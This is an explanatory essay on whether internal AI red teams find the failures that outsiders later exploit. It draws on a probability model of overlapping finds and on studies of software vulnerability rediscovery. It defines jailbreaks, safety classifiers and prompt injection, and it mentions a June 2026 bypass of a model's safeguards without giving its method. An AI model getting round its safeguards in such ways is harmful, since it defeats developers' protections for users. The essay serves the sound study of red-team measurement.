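# Do Internal Red Teams Find the Failures That Adversaries Later Exploit?

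## The question and the terms it uses

Red teaming is attacking a system, with its owner's permission, to find its failures before someone hostile does. The people or programs that attack it are the red team. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace the name to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussia and red pieces for the enemy. The American military kept the colours in its Cold War simulations, and in the 1980s the US National Security Agency began using red teams to attack classified computer systems. Few people in AI knew the term when ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Less than a year later, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to that time.

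A company that red-teams its own product hopes its staff will find the dangerous failures before adversaries do, but outsiders can't easily tell whether they did. Suppose a developer tests an AI model for weeks and releases it, and a few days later someone outside the company reports a way to make the model do something the developer meant to prevent. Outsiders cannot tell from the report whether the developer's testers missed the failure or found it during testing, judged it minor and let the release go ahead.

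In June 2026, within three days of the release of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the US government learned of a way around the model's safeguards that Amazon researchers had found. Testers inside and outside Anthropic had spent thousands of hours attacking those safeguards, and Anthropic had said at release that narrow bypasses would exist. Neither Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* nor its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) establishes whether the testers had already found this bypass.

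### The vocabulary

A failure is a way of making a system do what its developer meant to prevent, or a harmful behaviour that the system shows unprompted. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a shared system for reporting AI flaws, uses "flaw" to mean much the same thing. Its definition includes flaws that involve no malice and those that have not yet caused harm.

Several other terms come from software security. A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone breach its security. For example, a program that writes past the end of the memory reserved for a piece of data can give whoever supplied the data control of the machine. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not know about or has not yet fixed. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026) cites an earlier study that identified 18 vulnerabilities that attackers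 had exploited for an average of 312 days before disclosure. A bug bounty is a programme that pays outsiders for reporting failures. According to Infosecurity Magazine, OpenAI's security bounty rewarded reports of 409 vulnerabilities between April 2023 and March 2026.

The remaining terms are specific to AI. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, so that it will, for example, write malware it would normally refuse to write. Many jailbreaks are narrow and unlock one specific behaviour, while a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them, so that the same technique gets the model to write malware, break into systems and steal data. Developers increasingly put a safety classifier between the user and the model. This is a separate, smaller model that screens requests and answers and blocks dangerous ones. Anthropic's classifiers for Fable 5, for instance,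 should stop a request to build a chain of software exploits.

### Who reaches a failure

The internal red team works for the developer, mostly before release, and its findings go straight to people who can change the system.

Invited outside testers do similar work for a different employer. For Fable 5 they included the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private firms. They complicate any count, because what they find before release adds to the developer's knowledge but isn't evidence of its own staff's skill. A bug bounty extends the invitation to almost anyone and continues it after release. A researcher who probes a public model uninvited and then reports the result wants the failure fixed, and so fits best with the outside testers.

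Malicious users want what the failure gives them. They have no reason to tell the developer about it and good reasons to keep quiet.

Ordinary users can run into failures without attacking the system, as when someone asks a coding assistant to tidy a folder and it deletes the wrong files. Longpre and colleagues argue that developers cannot identify all the critical flaws in general-purpose systems, particularly once people use them in settings the developers did not anticipate, and ordinary users are the people in those settings.

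Published software vulnerabilities give a rough idea of how many flaws internal teams find compared with outsiders, at least among finders who want credit. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, collected about 177,000 vulnerabilities published between January 2024 and October 2026 and looked for the finder of each in advisories, bounty records and code changes. Individual researchers found 53%, other organisations 16.5%, and the software maker's own team 4%. He could not identify a finder for 27%. At thirteen large US firms, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, the internal share was 13% before they gained early access to a new AI model for finding flaws.

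The 4% does not measure how well internal teams find flaws. Mosk counted a find as internal only on explicit evidence, so some of the flaws without a named finder are probably internal finds too. More importantly, his data cover only disclosed vulnerabilities, and a flaw that a company's testers catch before the product ships usually leaves no public trace.

### Finding, reporting and exploiting

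Finding a failure, reporting it, and using it to do harm are separate events, and each can happen without the next.

In software, a researcher who finds a flaw usually tells the maker, either directly, through a bounty programme or through a coordinating body. The maker commonly gets a fixed period, often 90 days, to prepare a fix. An authorised issuer typically reserves an identifier for the flaw in an international list, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), and publishes the entry when the flaw becomes public, usually together with the fix. Separate catalogues list the vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. In Mosk's data, these catalogues show exploitation of about 1% of vulnerabilities within two or three months of publication. Outsiders therefore find many more failures than adversaries exploit, and an internal team could be good at finding the failures in one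 group and bad at finding those in the other.

Although there are many entries, the dates of these events are often missing. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy took 3,758 vulnerabilities with evidence of exploitation and looked for machine-readable dates for the other events in their histories. They found a disclosure date for 98%, a discovery date for 9.6%, and a date on which someone told the maker for none. The discovery dates are doubtful because all but one came from Red Hat, which distributes other people's software, and give the day Red Hat learned of the flaw. More than half of the discovery dates fall after the public disclosure.

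Their paper also shows how mixing up two events can distort a measurement. One data feed had recorded the publication of attack code as an attack, and these entries supplied 40% of the exploitation dates in their first measurement. After they relabelled the entries, the number of vulnerabilities apparently exploited before disclosure fell from 458 to 86.

Flaws in AI systems are harder to report. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents and found that many researchers did not know which reporting systems existed or which applied to their case. Only three of the 12 accepted anonymous reports. Many jailbreaks are posted on social media instead. A report also does not prove that a failure occurred. According to Kovacs in SecurityWeek, Anthropic examined one outsider's claimed jailbreak in June 2026 and concluded that some of the outputs had not come from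 the model in question.

### What became of the failure before release

When an outsider finds a failure, how we judge the internal red team depends on which of four statuses the failure had on the day of release.

- Found and fixed. The testers hit the failure, the developer changed the system, and if the fix holds nobody outside ever meets it.
- Known and accepted. The developer had found or foreseen the failure and released the system anyway. Majumdar and colleagues regard this as normal, since organisations "do not need to address every risk that red teamers identify".
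- Not found. The testers were looking for failures of this kind and did not reach this one.
- Outside the scope of testing. Nobody had asked the testers to look.

Only the third is plainly a miss by the red team. The fourth may also be a serious error, but whoever set the scope is responsible for it, and more skilled testers would not have prevented it.

The first possibility makes the overlap hard to measure. Suppose a red team finds nine failures out of ten and the developer fixes all nine. Outsiders can then report only the tenth, so a tally of their reports would make it appear that the red team had found none of the failures outsiders found. The quantity of interest is recall, the share of failures the internal red team had already found among those that outsiders find or would find if they had not been fixed. Counting the fixed failures gives the red team credit for them but also makes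 recall hard to observe.

Accepted failures raise a different problem, because a developer can accept a category of failure without having seen the specific failures in it. Anthropic said of Fable 5 that perfect resistance to jailbreaks did not appear possible, so it aimed to make them either narrow or very expensive to produce, and to watch for successful attacks. That amounts to accepting narrow jailbreaks in general. It is less clear whether Anthropic should be counted as having found each narrow jailbreak that later appears, and a developer has an obvious interest in saying yes. A dated internal record of the particular failure would be better evidence than a general warning at launch.

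Scope is also hard to define. In July 2026 Anthropic published a list of what its cybersecurity classifiers do not cover, including game cheating and scams that involve no malware. Other classifiers cover some of these. The company also said that it does not try to stop people from getting Claude to reveal its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, so this is not a failure in the sense above. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from its public safety bounty but runs private bounty campaigns on certain kinds of harm, such as biological risk. However, a bounty's scope determines only what outsiders get paid for and does not show what the company's own staff tested.

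### Why the evidence starts with software

Rediscovery is the finding of one failure by two parties working independently. Measuring how often it happens requires a list that distinguishes each failure from the others and, preferably, records who found it and when. Software security has such a list in the CVE records, and Bonhomme and Dulaunoy worked from 418,263 of them. Researchers were already modelling the life cycle of vulnerabilities in 2000. CVE issuers can also reject an entry that duplicates another, so somebody routinely has to decide whether two findings are the same. Studies of rediscovery can use these decisions as data.

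AI has nothing comparable yet. The reporting forms that Longpre and colleagues compared have between 7 and 53 fields, and they classify flaws and harms under incompatible schemes. The software figures are therefore the starting point, but two differences limit how far they apply to AI models.

A model's behaviour is probabilistic, so the same request can get a refusal on one run and an answer on the next. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) put 876 harmful requests to four small open models, 20 times each, varying the random seed and the temperature, which controls how much chance affects the choice of words. A separate model judged whether each reply refused, partly complied or complied. The verdict changed at least once for 18% to 28% of the requests, depending on the model tested. With the temperature at zero, where the replies should hardly vary, it still changed for 5% to 12%.

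Some of this variation is noise from the judge, and requests for copyrighted text, where the models seemed unsure whether to refuse, were far less stable than the rest. Requests about self-harm barely moved. Larsen also used small models and plain requests without jailbreaks, so the percentages should not be carried over to the strongest current systems. But at any rate of variation, a tester can try the right prompt and still record a refusal. If a prompt gets past the safeguards one time in twenty, a tester who tries it once has a 5% chance of seeing the failure. If fifty outsiders each try it once, the chance that at least one sees it is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. Software also has intermittent flaws, such as those that depend on the exact timing of two operations, but in software they are a special case.

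Reporting rules can make the rarer failures even harder to see. According to the website LLMBase, OpenAI's safety bounty pays for certain attacks on AI agents only if they work at least half the time. The prompt that works one time in twenty would fall well short of that.

The other difference is that an AI failure often has no single line of code to repair. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that small code changes often fix software vulnerabilities, while many of the best-known weaknesses of AI systems have no known fix. Researchers have spent over a decade studying images altered to fool image classifiers, with little progress on robustness. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) takes a similar view of prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions contained in text it reads while working. It calls this a residual risk that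 no product can fully remove. Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection* quotes the agency contrasting prompt injection with SQL injection, which programmers can mitigate completely. SQL injection is an old software flaw in which a database mistakes a visitor's input for a command.

Some conventional systems cannot be properly patched either. Sinha and colleagues cite Spectre, a class of flaws in modern processors, and the protocol that routes traffic across the internet. But such cases are exceptions in conventional software and common in AI, where a repair is often only partial. After the bypass of June 2026, for example, Anthropic introduced a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless requests than before.

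This probably makes known and accepted failures more common in AI than in software, since a developer who waited to fix every known failure might never release anything. It also makes it harder to tell whether two findings are the same failure. In software, if one small patch fixes both, they were very likely the same flaw. Sinha and colleagues suggest treating an unpatchable AI weakness as a class and each specific way of exploiting it as a separate vulnerability. Two testers might then find the same class but different vulnerabilities, and the overlap between their findings would be complete or zero depending on the match rule, the rule that decides when two findings count as the same failure.

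## Why two groups of searchers find the same failure or different ones

Suppose two groups search the same system without talking to each other, and an agreed rule determines when two failures count as the same. The number of failures that both groups find depends partly on how many each group finds, and partly on whether the failures that are easy for one group to find are also easy for the other. A short probability model separates these two effects.

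### The model

Suppose the system contains N failures, and group A finds failure i with probability a_i and group B finds it with probability b_i. On average, A finds N × mean(a) failures and B finds N × mean(b). If the groups search independently, both find failure i with probability a_i × b_i, and the expected overlap is the sum of these products over all N failures.

The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, so:

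expected overlap = Σ a_i b_i = N × [mean(a) × mean(b) + cov(a, b)]

The covariance of a_i and b_i is positive if the failures that A finds easily tend to be easy for B too, and negative if they tend to be hard for B. If it is zero, the two groups overlap as much as they would by chance, so if each finds 6% of all failures, 0.36% of all failures are found by both.

"Independently" here means that, for any given failure, whether A finds it doesn't change B's chances of finding it. Two independent groups can still overlap far more than chance would suggest, because some failures are easy for everyone to find. If B has read A's report, B is no longer searching independently, and finding the same failure doesn't count as a rediscovery.

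In a system with 1,000 failures, 50 might be easy to find and 950 hard. If each group finds any easy failure with probability 0.8 and any hard one with probability 0.02, it will find about 40 easy failures and 19 hard ones, 59 in total. The two groups will share about 32, nearly all of them easy, so each will have found 55% of what the other found. With zero covariance, they would share three or four.

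Together, the two groups have missed about 914 of the 1,000 failures, even though each has found 55% of what the other found. The 55% averages two very different rates, because each group has found 80% of the other's easy failures and 2% of its hard ones.

### Programs that fail together

The model comes from research on N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the system goes with the majority of their outputs, in the hope that the teams make different mistakes. Engineers first proposed this method in 1978, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). Early analyses assumed that separately written programs would fail independently, so two programs that each fail once in a thousand runs would fail together once in a million.

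Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that programs written separately do not necessarily fail independently. They assumed that some inputs are harder than others, and defined an input's difficulty as the proportion of programmers whose program would fail on it. The chance that two randomly chosen programs both fail on a random input is the square of the average difficulty plus the variance of the difficulty. This is the formula above with a and b equal, since the covariance of a quantity with itself is its variance. A variance is never negative, so on average the programs fail together at least as often as they would if their failures were independent. The two rates match only if every input is equally difficult, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications.

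If one red team has found a failure, it is probably one of the easier ones to find, so another team is more likely to find it too. The same effect occurs with two coins that each land tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another, when someone picks the condition at random before tossing both. Each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails 26% of the time, rather than the 25% expected if the tosses were independent, because seeing one coin land tails makes it a little more likely that the condition is the one that favours tails.

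Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the assumption directly. Students wrote 27 programs from a single specification, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. Each program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The experimenters told the students not to discuss the project with each other. They accepted a program only after it passed 200 random tests, and used a different set for each program because a common set might have removed the same faults from all of them. They then ran every program on a million more random cases and checked the results against a 28th program that had already been through several million tests.

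Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But in 1,255 of the million cases at least two programs failed together, and in two cases eight did. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would imply only about 126 cases in which at least two failed. Knight and Leveson's test statistic was 100.5, far above the 2.33 needed to reject independence with 99% confidence.

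About half of the faults Knight and Leveson found occurred in two or more programs, and the shared faults appeared at both universities. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles where they should have compared the angles, which goes wrong in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Knight and Leveson offer several possible explanations. Some parts of the problem may be harder for everyone. Programmers may also make many individual mistakes that compilers and tests catch more readily, leaving mainly the shared ones. Knight and Leveson could not tell from their experiment which explanation was right. The experiment used one small problem and mostly inexperienced programmers, and they did not know whether the result would extend to other programs. Some advocates of N-version programming attacked the work. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight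 and Leveson accuse them of misdescribing it.

*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that later experiments also found dependent failures. It adds that groups of three programs from the 1986 experiment, voting by majority, were still on average about ten times as reliable as single programs. The gain would have been much larger if the programs had failed independently.

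### When each group has its own easy failures

In Eckhardt and Lee's model, all programmers come from one population, so a given input is equally difficult for each of them. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extends the model to teams that use different methods, each with its own pattern of difficulty. The variance in difficulty across inputs then becomes a covariance between the two methods' difficulties, which can be negative. So, at least in theory, two programs can fail together less often than they would if they failed independently.

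Suppose two groups search for the same 1,000 failures, which are split into halves. Group A finds each failure in the first half with probability 0.10 and each one in the second half with probability 0.02, and group B's probabilities are reversed. On average, each group finds 60 failures, 50 in its own half and 10 in the other, and the two groups have two failures in common.

| | 50 easy failures, 950 hard | Each group has its own half |
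|---|---|---|
| Failures each group finds | 59 | 60 |
| Shared, if the covariance were zero | 3.5 | 3.6 |
| Shared | 32 | 2 |
| Shared, as a percentage of each group's finds | 55% | 3% |
| Failures neither group finds | 914 | 882 |

The groups find almost the same number of failures in both cases and leave almost the same number unseen, but the overlap is 55% in one and 3% in the other. So we can infer very little from the overlap alone about how many failures are left. Methods that use the formula in reverse, to estimate the unseen failures from the overlap, require an assumption about the covariance.

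*Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) extends the model from programs that fail to people who look for faults. It uses the probability of missing a fault, which gives the same covariance as the probability of finding one. Its data come from a laboratory experiment in which computer science students looked for faults in two simulated railway signalling programs. 27 students read the code, and 36 tested the programs by running them. Each program contained eight planted faults taken from real signalling work.

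The covariance was slightly positive for the first program (+0.004) and negative for the second (−0.038). In the second program, 15% of the code readers and 94% of the testers missed one fault, while 81% of the readers and 28% of the testers missed another. A reader and a tester on that program would share about 2.0 of the eight faults on average, compared with 2.3 if the covariance were zero. These estimates are rough because each program had only eight faults. Still, the sign differed between two similar programs searched by the same people with the same two methods, so it would be risky to assume a sign for an AI system that nobody has measured.

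### Recall and the rediscovery rate

People use "overlap" for at least two quantities. One is recall, the share of the failures found by outsiders that the internal red team also found. If A is the internal red team and B is everyone outside, recall is approximately Σ a_i b_i divided by Σ b_i. The other is the rediscovery rate, the share of all recorded failures that at least one other independent party found within a stated period, whoever the parties are.

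In the example with 50 easy failures, recall is 55%. The two groups recorded 86 different failures in total, and both recorded 32 of them, so the rediscovery rate is 38%.

If 100 outsiders replace group B, each searching independently and as capable as the whole of group B was, together they find all 50 easy failures and about 824 of the 950 hard ones. The internal team has still found the same 59 failures, so its recall falls from 55% to about 6%. The rediscovery rate rises from 38% to about 71% because the outsiders find many of the same failures as each other.

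The two figures therefore measure different things. If the rediscovery rate is high, someone who finds a failure and keeps it secret should expect others to find it too, but the developer may not be among them. If a hundred outsiders ran the same tool and the internal team lacked it, the rediscovery rate could be close to 100% while recall was zero.

A red team's recall also isn't fixed, because it depends on how many outsiders are searching and for how long. A claim that an internal team "finds 80% of what outsiders find" needs to specify which outsiders and what period.

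### The selection effect

Outsiders can't find failures that have already been fixed, so recall measured from exploited failures can be badly wrong. Suppose attackers would find 100 failures if the developer fixed nothing, and the internal red team has found 70 of these, which the developer has fixed in every copy in use. Attackers can then exploit only the other 30, none of which the red team found, so the measured recall is 0% even though the true recall is 70%. It would also be 0% if the team had found 99 of the failures and the developer had fixed them all, or if the team had found none.

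Failures that the developer knew about and accepted push the figure up again. Say the red team found 80 of the 100, and the developer fixed 70 and released the system with the other 10. Attackers can then exploit 30 failures, and 10 of those appear in the developer's internal records, so recall counted from exploited failures is 33%. In general, if the red team found a share R of the failures attackers would find, and the developer fixed a share F of those same failures, the apparent recall is (R − F) / (1 − F). A developer could improve this number by fixing fewer of the failures it finds, so it would be a very bad target.

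Fixing failures also changes the mix that remains. In the example with 50 easy failures, once the developer has fixed everything group A found, about 10 easy failures and 931 hard ones are left. Group B is just as skilled as A, but it now finds about 27 failures instead of the 59 it would have found without the fixes. A missed all 27, and about 19 of them are hard. Someone who read only B's report would see these misses but not the 40 easy failures that A found and the developer fixed.

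Littlewood and colleagues prove that whenever some faults are harder to find than others, a second pass with the same method finds fewer of the remaining faults than it would if the two passes were independent. The faults that survive the first pass tend to be the ones that method has trouble finding. If two methods are equally good when repeated, using each once works better than using either twice. This is a reason to want outside testers who overlap little with the internal team.

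### What moves the covariance

The clearest recent evidence concerns shared tools. Willison (2026) reproduces a statement by the developer Willy Tarreau, who said that reports to the security list of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, had grown from two or three a week about two years earlier to between five and ten a day. The list was also receiving duplicates daily for the first time. TechRadar's *'Almost entirely unmanageable'* (2026) reports that a month later Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux, blamed "different people finding the same things with the same tools". Some of this duplication would have come from the volume alone, since ten times as many searchers make about a hundred times as many pairs who might match. But Torvalds's explanation fits the model, because people who run the same AI tool on the same code have nearly the same a_i for every flaw, even if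 they know nothing of each other.

Different tools can find very different flaws in the same software. The security company Echo ran three AI models on the same three open-source projects, using the same search framework and validation process. Mitchell (2026), in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*, reports that 121 potential issues remained after Echo removed repeats and false positives. One was found by all three models, 20 by two models, and 100 by only one model, a rediscovery rate of 17%. Some of the divergence may not come from differences between the models, because one model run twice might also return two different lists. Even so, a defender who relies on one model should not expect it to find most of what an attacker will find with another.

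Shared training probably has a similar effect to shared tools, though the evidence is less direct. Knight and Leveson blamed the cosine mistake on a poor grasp of numerical analysis, a gap shared by students at two universities on opposite sides of the country. When asked which parts of the problem had been hardest, the programmers gave surprisingly similar answers. An outside tester who learned red teaming from the same papers as the internal staff may have the same blind spots, despite working for a different employer.

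Two groups are more likely to find different failures when they have different kinds of access. In the railway experiment, the code readers missed 70% of the faults involving one labelling rule, while the testers missed 29%. Of the remaining faults, the readers missed 33% and the testers 55%. An internal red team may be able to examine a model with its safeguards switched off, or see why a safety classifier let a request through, while most outsiders have only the public product. Each group will then easily find some failures that are hard for the other to find.

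Incentives affect where people direct their effort. A bounty that pays only for attacks that work at least half the time steers researchers away from attacks that succeed less often, which a malicious user has no such reason to ignore. But money is not the only incentive. The widely used data-transfer program curl ended its bug bounty on 1 February 2026. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, describes good reports arriving in large volumes afterwards in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026).

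The overlap between two groups also depends on when it is measured, because searchers tend to find easy failures first. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini cite a study of large IBM systems in which a third of the faults discovered were so rare that each caused a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. Nobody would ever see such a fault on a single machine, but across two million machines it would cause a failure about once a day. An overlap measured in the first week after release will therefore consist mostly of easy failures, and recall will usually fall as outsiders find the harder ones.

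The last influence is the goal of the search, though two teams looking for the same kind of harm will not necessarily find many of the same failures. In the example with two halves, the groups share only two failures because each concentrates on its own half. If B switched to A's half with its skill unchanged, they would share about five. That is still under 9% of what each group finds, because no failure in that example is easy for either group to find.

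Teams with the same goal can also disagree about whether a finding meets it. In Echo's study, one model rated an issue critical, a second rated it high, and a third classified it as documented behaviour, not a vulnerability. Testing showed that its severity was low. A comparison of their reports would count the third model as having missed the issue, although it had found the behaviour and classified it differently.

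## How often independent researchers find the same software flaw

Pre-2026 estimates of the rediscovery rate for software vulnerabilities range from under 1% to about 40%. Much of the spread comes from differences in what the researchers counted and for how long. They could not observe discoveries directly, so they relied on later events that leave a record, usually a report to the software's maker. Each study also had its own rule for when two reports counted as a rediscovery.

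### Counting duplicate reports

Suppose a researcher reports a flaw to Microsoft, and Microsoft takes three months to fix it. Anyone else who finds the flaw during those months may report it too. Once the fix is public, another report would earn little money or credit, so the reports mostly stop. Studies based on reports can therefore detect a rediscovery only if it happens between the first report and the public fix.

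Ozment (2005), in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, applied this method to the security bulletins that Microsoft published from 2002 to 2004. The bulletins covered 288 vulnerabilities and credited a finder for 182 of them. When a bulletin named more than one finder, Ozment checked their published reports or emailed them to find out whether they had worked together. He confirmed that 14 of the 182 vulnerabilities (7.7%) had been found independently, twelve by two finders and two by three.

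Ozment was responding to Eric Rescorla, who had argued that rediscovery was rare enough to ignore. Fourteen confirmed cases are enough to refute that argument, but the 7.7% figure is rough. Microsoft may not have credited every later finder, and it may sometimes have treated two different flaws as one. The figure also leaves out Microsoft's staff, who presumably found some of the 106 vulnerabilities but were not credited. If an employee and one outsider both found a flaw, the bulletin would probably have credited only the outsider, and Ozment would have counted no rediscovery.

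For the 14 rediscovered flaws, Microsoft took between 43 and 758 days to publish a fix. It learned of the flaw that took longest to fix in 2002, a second finder reported it in August 2004, and the fix came out that October. If Microsoft had fixed the flaw within three months, there would have been no second report to count. Ozment wanted to know whether slower fixes led to more rediscoveries, but he couldn't tell because too many finders had forgotten when they made their reports.

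Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner (2013) briefly examined rediscovery in a study comparing bug bounties with hiring security staff. Later accounts of their result for Google's Chrome browser disagree. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) gives a mean rediscovery rate of 4.6%, while CERT/CC, which coordinates the disclosure of vulnerabilities, gives 15 flaws out of 668, or 2.25%. Both rates are well below Ozment's figure, and they may be different calculations from the same data.

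Herr and colleagues assembled a much larger dataset from four open-source projects: the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android operating system, and OpenSSL, an encryption library that much of the web relies on. They counted a flaw as rediscovered if at least two different parties had reported it. They included only flaws of high or critical severity, except for OpenSSL, where they also included medium ones.

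| Software | Period | Flaws | Found by at least two parties | Rediscovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Firefox | 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL | 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2009–2017 | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

The overall rate of 12.7% mostly reflects Chrome, which supplied two thirds of the flaws. The OpenSSL rate of 3.5% is unreliable. In 2014 a Google engineer and the Finnish company Codenomicon found the Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL within days of each other, but OpenSSL's records list only the engineer as the finder, so the count omits this rediscovery. Including it would raise the OpenSSL rate to 5.3%.

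Some flaws received several repeat reports, and one received eleven. About 20% of the rediscovered flaws in Chrome had two or more repeats, compared with about 6% expected if every flaw had been equally likely to receive another report. For Firefox and Android, the shares were around 30%, compared with an expected 7% and 12%. The model of easy and hard flaws predicts this excess, because a flaw that two people have found is probably an easy one. Some of the excess may have other causes. Flaws that took longer to fix had more time to receive reports, and Herr and colleagues warn that people sometimes report the same flaw under several names to earn more from a bounty.

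### Errors in the first version

The 12.7% figure corrects a higher one that Herr and colleagues published in July 2017, based on more than 4,300 vulnerabilities. The abstract of that first version, which Schneier (2017) reproduced in *Measuring Vulnerability Rediscovery*, gave a rate of 15% to 20% within a year. The first version listed 468 of 3,397 Chrome flaws as rediscovered, according to the passage quoted in CyberSecPolitics' *Something is very wrong with Belfer bug* (2017).

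The study had relied on the "duplicate" label in Google's bug database, which Google applied more loosely than the researchers realised. Google's testing system, ClusterFuzz, feeds junk data to the browser until it crashes, then files the crash as a bug. ClusterFuzz had often filed the same flaw twice, so both entries came from Google. Other duplicates were repeat reports by the same person.

For the October revision, the researchers checked the Chrome duplicates by hand and kept only those reported by two different parties. They also dropped flaws that had never reached Chrome's stable release, the version most people use. These changes removed more than half of the rediscoveries but also nearly half of the flaws, so the rediscovery rate fell only from 13.8% to 10.8%. The Firefox rate fell from 17.1% to 14.0% after similar checks.

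### Matches between Google and outsiders

Under these rules, Google can still be one of the two parties. On 17 January 2015 the company found a flaw in Chrome's speech recognition code, and 19 days later the Zero Day Initiative, which passes researchers' findings on to software makers, reported the same flaw. An estimate of an internal team's recall would count matches like this one, but Herr and colleagues do not separate them from cases in which two outsiders found the same flaw.

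The records probably miss many flaws found by both insiders and outsiders. In March 2012 two outsiders reported the same Chrome flaw a week apart, and a member of Chrome's security team later noted in the comments that Google had found it too. If only one outsider had reported it, the study would have missed the overlap with Google, because it searched for duplicate reports, not remarks in the comments. People at Cisco, Apple and OpenSSL also said that fixes for flaws found internally might go unrecorded. The 12.7% therefore can't be used to estimate recall, even for Google.

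### How soon the second finder arrives

Herr and colleagues found that more than 60% of the rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the first report. For Chrome, where they had exact dates, a second party had reported 6.9% of the flaws within a month and 10.2% within a year.

The Android evidence is weaker because Google supplied the dates grouped by month. Only 20 of the 77 second reports came in the same month as the first. The figure of more than 60% within a month comes from dividing a rediscovery rate of 13.9% "at one month" by the eventual rate of 21.9%, but the July abstract gave 13.9% as the rate within 60 days. It is safer to say that most Android rediscoveries came within two months.

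The method would record many rediscoveries in a flaw's first month even if older flaws were just as likely to be rediscovered. Suppose that an unfixed flaw has a 5% chance of rediscovery every month, however old it is, and that the maker fixes half of the remaining flaws each month. About half of all recorded rediscoveries would then fall in the first month, because the maker fixes most flaws quickly. The recorded rediscovery rate would be about 7%, but if the maker left the flaws unfixed for a year, outsiders would rediscover 46% of them.

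The 46% figure is the relevant one when a developer knows about a flaw and chooses to leave it open. The developer cannot assume that the low rate among quickly fixed flaws applies.

### A private stock of zero-days

People who find vulnerabilities in order to use or sell them don't report them, so none of these studies could start from their finds. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) could, because a private research group, called BUSBY in the report, gave Ablon and Bogart access to data on its own stock. The data covered 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016. An exploit is a program that uses a vulnerability to attack a system. Ablon and Bogart, who worked at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, wanted to help governments decide whether to keep a zero-day secret or tell the software's maker. That decision depends partly on how likely someone else is to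 find the same flaw.

Ablon's slides for a talk at the Black Hat security conference set out the calculation:

1. Choose an interval, such as 365 days.
2. At the end of each interval, count the share of the stock that somebody else has found and made public.
3. Throw those exploits out, keep the rest, and add whatever BUSBY finds during the next interval.
4. Take the median share across all the intervals.

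The result was 0.87% for 90-day intervals, 5.76% for 365-day intervals, and about 40% for a single interval covering all 14 years.

These medians are hard to interpret. The median for 30-day intervals was zero because in at least half of them nobody published anything from the stock, yet outsiders eventually published about 40% of it. Four 90-day periods at 0.87% would add up to about 3.4%, well short of the one-year median of 5.76%. The 40% figure also isn't the chance that someone will find a given flaw within 14 years, because BUSBY had held many of its exploits for much less time.

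Ablon and Bogart also used the 127 exploits with good enough dates to estimate that an exploit lasts 6.9 years on average before someone else finds the flaw and makes it public. Their model assumes that the risk of discovery stays constant, so the chance of this happening in any one year is 1 − e^(−1/6.9), or 13.5%, more than twice their headline figure. Their 95% confidence interval for the average life, 5.39 to 8.84 years, corresponds to a yearly chance of between 11% and 17%.

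It isn't obvious which estimate is better. The 5.76% draws on 192 exploits, including some without good dates, which may have lasted longer than the other 127. But a median gives little weight to years when outsiders found much of the stock. Anyone who quotes "5.7% a year" from this study should probably mention the other estimate too.

### Objections to the RAND data

Outsiders can't settle the matter because the data are secret. Hanno Böck called the conclusions "almost entirely meaningless" and pointed out that BUSBY had held back 20 to 30 exploits as too sensitive and that readers don't know what else it filtered out. They also don't know whether BUSBY could veto the report. A company that deals in zero-days benefits if people believe rediscovery is rare, and Böck complained that the report never discusses this conflict of interest.

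The security company Risk Based Security made a similar complaint about the closed data, in a post now on Flashpoint's website. It built its own public dataset from Microsoft's credits, mainly to show how easily such data can be misread. One flaw had nine separate finders. In another case, Microsoft credited the same researcher twice, through two programmes that pay for vulnerabilities, so someone counting carelessly would have recorded two independent finders.

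Böck also objected that Ablon and Bogart could compare BUSBY's stock only with flaws that had become public, while governments want to know whether their adversaries have found the same flaws. This problem would remain even if BUSBY published everything. Ablon and Bogart used the public as a stand-in for adversaries and admitted that this was a weak assumption. Ablon repeated the caveat in CyberScoop's *Zero-day study*, saying that a hostile government might be quietly exploiting a flaw that the study had counted as undiscovered.

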